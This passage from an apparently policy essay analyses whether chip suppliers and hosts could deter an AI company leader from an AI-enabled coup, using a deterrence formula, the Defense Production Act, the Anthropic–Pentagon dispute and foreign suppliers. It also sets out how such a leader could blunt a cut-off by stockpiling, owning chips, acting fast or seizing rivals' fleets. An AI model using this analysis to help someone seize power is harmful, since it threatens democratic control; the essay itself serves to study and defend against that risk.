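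That might be enough to staff a government, but the American labor force is about 170 million people, and chips in practice run well below their peak performance. A ruler who wanted to replace most workers would need a much larger fleet or much better software, so cutting off new chips could force the ruler to keep relying on people who might refuse orders.

A chip cut-off hurts a leader more the further ahead they plan. A company that expects its fleet to triple every year plans to have 3, 9 and 27 times its present capacity at the end of the next three years. If suppliers cut it off and it loses 5% of its capacity each year, it would have 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86 times instead. Summed over the three years, that is 93% less capacity than it expected. For a leader who looks only three months ahead, the loss is about 25%.

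Whether this deters a leader depends on how much they want those chips compared with political power. If a failed attempt is worth nothing to the leader, a simple model is that the leader holds back when

p × (V − q × C) < W

- *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds.
- *V* is the value to the leader of ruling with a normal supply of chips.
- *C* is how much of that value a permanent cut-off would remove.
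- *q* is the chance that suppliers refuse and keep refusing.
- *W* is the value of remaining a chief executive.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that V is 100, C is 80, W is 30 and p is 50%. The leader holds back only if q is above 50%. If the chance of success rises to 80%, q has to be above 78%. If the leader mainly wants to rule and C is only 20, even the certainty of a cut-off won't deter them.

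### When an early advantage is enough

C may be low because a ruler has other sources of power. Many governments have stayed in power for decades without advanced AI, using armies, police and tax revenue. A leader might need an early advantage in AI only to win control of these. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If the same holds for AI-enabled coups, the leader needs a decisive advantage only for a short time.

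A successful takeover also changes who the ruler's opponents are. Beforehand, they include other AI companies in the same country. Afterwards, the ruler may be able to take those companies' chips or stop their deliveries, so that the only chip fleets still growing are abroad. A foreign government could then gain a large lead over the ruler but be unwilling to intervene, and the opponents at home would be no stronger than before.

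The deterrent also weakens if the ruler can restore supply, because this reduces q.

### Compelling American suppliers

The main American law for this purpose is the Defense Production Act of 1950. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Lawfare, 2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein divides the powers in Title I of the act into two kinds. The president can move defense orders to the front of a company's queue, which the government does regularly. The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions national defense seems to require. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as copper and aluminum.

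Suppliers would have little time to resist. The Federal Register's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) normally gives companies 10 or 15 days to accept or reject a priority order, but as little as six hours in an emergency. Refusing an allocation order can be a crime, and eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* requires companies to accept every such order, with few exceptions, without charging more for it.

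A government would have a fairly strong legal case for ordering Nvidia to deliver GPUs. Rozenshtein doubts that the Act can make a company create a product it doesn't sell, and the regulations let companies reject orders for items they don't supply. That defense wouldn't help Nvidia with GPUs, which it already sells, but the company would have a better argument against an order to design a special chip or write new firmware. Because the allocation power also covers services and facilities, a president might try to use it to make hosts keep a company's machines running, though no court has tested that reading.

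The law does set some limits:

- **Only the president and officials with delegated authority can use it.** The head of an AI company would first have to control the presidency or have the president as an ally.
- **The president must make certain findings.** The material must be scarce and essential to defense, and there must be no other way to meet the need without serious disruption to civilian buyers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).
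- **It no longer allows the government to requisition property.** Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.
- **Most of it is temporary.** It lapsed in October and November 2025. A stopgap law moved its next expiry to December 11, 2026, as the bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) shows. The president signed that law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

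A bill that cleared its House committee 41–0 in April 2026 would extend the Act to 2031 but limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. That limit would do little to restrain a president who was part of the attempt, because the president can declare a national emergency.

A leader who has already overthrown the constitution may not care what the Act allows. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a blogger who worked at a frontier AI company, similarly assumes that any determined government will change laws that get in its way. Still, legal authority would matter early on, while a supplier's managers and lawyers were deciding whether to obey. An order under a familiar statute gives them a reason to comply, and criminal penalties make refusal personally risky.

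Compulsion would probably work better for obtaining chips than for obtaining research. In jhallard's thought experiment, the government forces an AI company to change its model. Senior researchers leave, the rest work more slowly, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. Finished GPUs work just as well if the seller was unwilling, but designing the next generation takes years of effort from engineers who could quit. A ruler could therefore more easily force Nvidia to hand over its current products than keep it ahead of foreign competitors.

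jhallard estimates that redirecting new orders takes months or years, while moving existing data centers from one company to another could take weeks. A ruler in a hurry would therefore have more reason to seize rivals' running chips than to wait for new ones from Nvidia. The Act's requisition power, which would be relevant to such a seizure, has expired, but an order to allocate a host's services might have a similar effect.

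### The dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic

A dispute in February 2026 tested some of these powers. Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prohibited the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company agreed by February 27.

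Anthropic refused. Lawfare reported that on Friday the administration apparently dropped that threat and announced it would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, giving the military six months to stop using its services. Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost sales.

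The courts have disagreed about these measures. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

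The dispute is some evidence that a company will resist its government at great cost, so a chip supplier might too. It is weak evidence about the Act because the government never issued an order. Anthropic also had a better legal argument than a chip supplier would, since it could claim that it didn't offer a version of Claude without restrictions. Nvidia couldn't say that about its standard GPUs.

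The timing favors whoever controls the government. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to decide, and the court rulings on the two designations came six and seven months later. Courts can sometimes grant temporary restraining orders within days, as Rozenshtein notes, but a leader in the six-week case might secure control before a court made a final ruling.

Hegseth's order to contractors also showed how a government could impose a much harsher cut-off than any chip supplier could. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell services to the military, and they provide much of Anthropic's computing. Read literally, an order to stop all business with Anthropic would have covered that computing. Whichever side controlled the government, the leader or the leader's opponents, could use such an order against the other.

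### Suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands

American law can't compel TSMC's factories in Taiwan, the Korean memory makers or ASML. The Defense Production Act has no legal force outside the United States, as the Congressional Research Service's *Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs)* (2021) explains. The United States instead has agreements with some allies that let each government ask the other's companies to put its defense orders first.

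The Department of War lists such agreements with the Netherlands and South Korea but none with Taiwan. The agreements are not binding. Korean companies, for example, will promise only to make every reasonable effort, according to Defence Connect's *US and South Korea reach industrial resources acquisition agreement*. Companies made such promises with a lawful American government in mind and could easily withdraw them after a coup.

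The power to compel these companies belongs to their own governments. In September 2025, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, because it feared that the chief executive was moving technology and production abroad. The order was the first use of the Goods Availability Act since 1952, according to Evertiq's *Netherlands lifts control of Nexperia after talks with China* (2025). Other board members brought a separate case, in which an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

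When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, it didn't secure the company's whole supply chain. China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese affiliates, which assembled and tested its chips, and car factories around the world ran short of them, according to the law firm CMS. The Dutch government lifted its order in November, after talks with China. An American ruler who took control of Nvidia would have a similar problem, because Nvidia depends on factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

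TSMC's American factories are subject to American law, and the company is building more. In July 2026, it expanded its U.S. plans to 12 facilities and $265 billion in investment, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Taiwan has tried to keep the best technology at home. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* describes a proposed rule that would keep overseas factories two generations behind those in Taiwan, which could mean a lag of two to four years. A ruler who seized the Arizona plants would still need parts, materials and expertise from abroad to keep them running.

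Washington might succeed in pressuring suppliers that it can't legally compel. Taiwan relies on American weapons and support against China, and most of TSMC's revenue comes from American customers. In January 2026, Taiwan reached a trade deal that set a 15% tariff on its exports, while its chipmakers invested hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026). TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix also need yearly American approval to supply their factories in China. This gives Washington little leverage over TSMC, whose Nanjing factory brings in only about 2.4% of its revenue according to DIGITIMES, but more over Samsung and SK Hynix, which make much of their memory in China. ASML also depends on the United States, because it builds the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego.

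A foreign government facing a new American ruler would therefore have to weigh its objection to the coup against its own security. Taiwan might decide that refusing to supply chips was too dangerous, especially if the ruler seemed likely to stay in power and China looked threatening. The value of *q* depends mostly on decisions like these, and there is no good way to estimate it.

### The incentive to stockpile and move early

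A leader who expects a cut-off has reason to prepare, most obviously by stockpiling chips. Huawei is a commercial example. In May 2020, the United States announced a rule that would stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips, but allowed 120 days for orders already in production. Huawei rushed to stockpile chips before September. This softened the loss but did not prevent it, and the company's revenue fell by 29% in 2021.

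Storing accelerators is an expensive way to gain time. If a company with 2 million H100e running kept another 1 million in reserve, L would increase by about 3.4 months in the earlier example. At $40,000 per installed H100, the reserve would cost around $40 billion, and the chips would become outdated in storage. Suppliers couldn't treat a large reserve as proof of a plot, because a company has innocent reasons to hold extra chips during a shortage.

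The threat of a cut-off could push a determined leader to own chips instead of renting them and to move fast, because a fast attempt with an owned fleet is the only one of the three cases that suppliers have no chance of stopping. This effect isn't purely harmful, since fast attempts leave less time to win supporters and so may be less likely to succeed.

The threat can also affect when the leader acts. If the company's lead grows from 1.5 times to 3 times over a year, L rises from 3.4 to 9.2 months, so the leader gains by waiting. Once the lead has peaked, every month of delay shortens L, and a leader who was already tempted would have to act or give up the opportunity. Forethought suggests that some leaders might not consider seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity, and a brief opportunity could force them to make a decision they would otherwise have put off.

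This pressure arises when the leader expects to lose supply even without attempting to seize control. A cut-off that follows only an actual attempt doesn't create it by itself, since a leader who does nothing keeps receiving chips. A supplier that slowed deliveries on a suspicion might bring about the attempt it feared, because the company would be at its strongest on the first day of the slowdown. Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat deters only if the other side believes it will escape punishment by complying. Suppliers would therefore need to say in advance what conduct would stop deliveries, and resume them if the suspicion proved wrong.

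### Staged deliveries and shorter leases

Suppliers could limit stockpiles by delivering chips in smaller batches, each just before the customer is ready to install it. If a company growing fourfold a year had one month of deliveries on site at the cut-off instead of three, L would be about two months shorter.

This could decide a close contest, but it wouldn't stop the six-week attempt. Nvidia already does something similar when it gives priority to customers whose data centers are ready. Going further would mean that a late shipment leaves a building idle. At the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 an hour per H100, delaying a million of them by a month would cost about $1.7 billion in lost computing. Honest companies would bear this cost too, and would depend more on their suppliers' goodwill.

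Shorter leases would give hosts leverage over chips that are already installed. If hosts stopped renewing a company's leases and the expiry dates were evenly spread, the company would keep the following shares of its rented chips.

| Lease length | Left after six weeks | Left after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 98% | 90% |
| 1 year | 88% | 50% |
| 3 months | 54% | 0% |

Hosts can already switch off machines in the middle of a lease, so the practical gain from declining to renew is legal. The host doesn't have to prove that the tenant did anything wrong, and it risks no claim for damages. That could shorten D, especially in the gradual case, where the evidence builds up slowly.

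Short leases would make data centers hard to finance. Hosts borrow against long contracts to build them, and lenders would charge more, or refuse, if the tenant could leave after three months. The tenant would also have to bargain again at every renewal, and a host with its own AI developer could take a competitor's capacity when the lease expired. AI companies could avoid these problems by buying their chips, and then no host could switch the chips off. A rule that made leases much shorter might therefore leave suppliers and hosts with less power over installed chips than they have now.

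Forethought recommends that AI companies share their most powerful systems with several independent groups, so that no small group has exclusive use of them. This would reduce the company's lead more directly. If sharing cut the lead over the strongest opponent from 2 times to 1.33 times, L would fall from 5.8 to 2.4 months, a bigger change than monthly deliveries would bring. The opponent would have the stronger AI before the attempt began, so sharing could help even against a leader who needed only weeks. However, it would also give more people access to dangerous abilities, which any of them could misuse.
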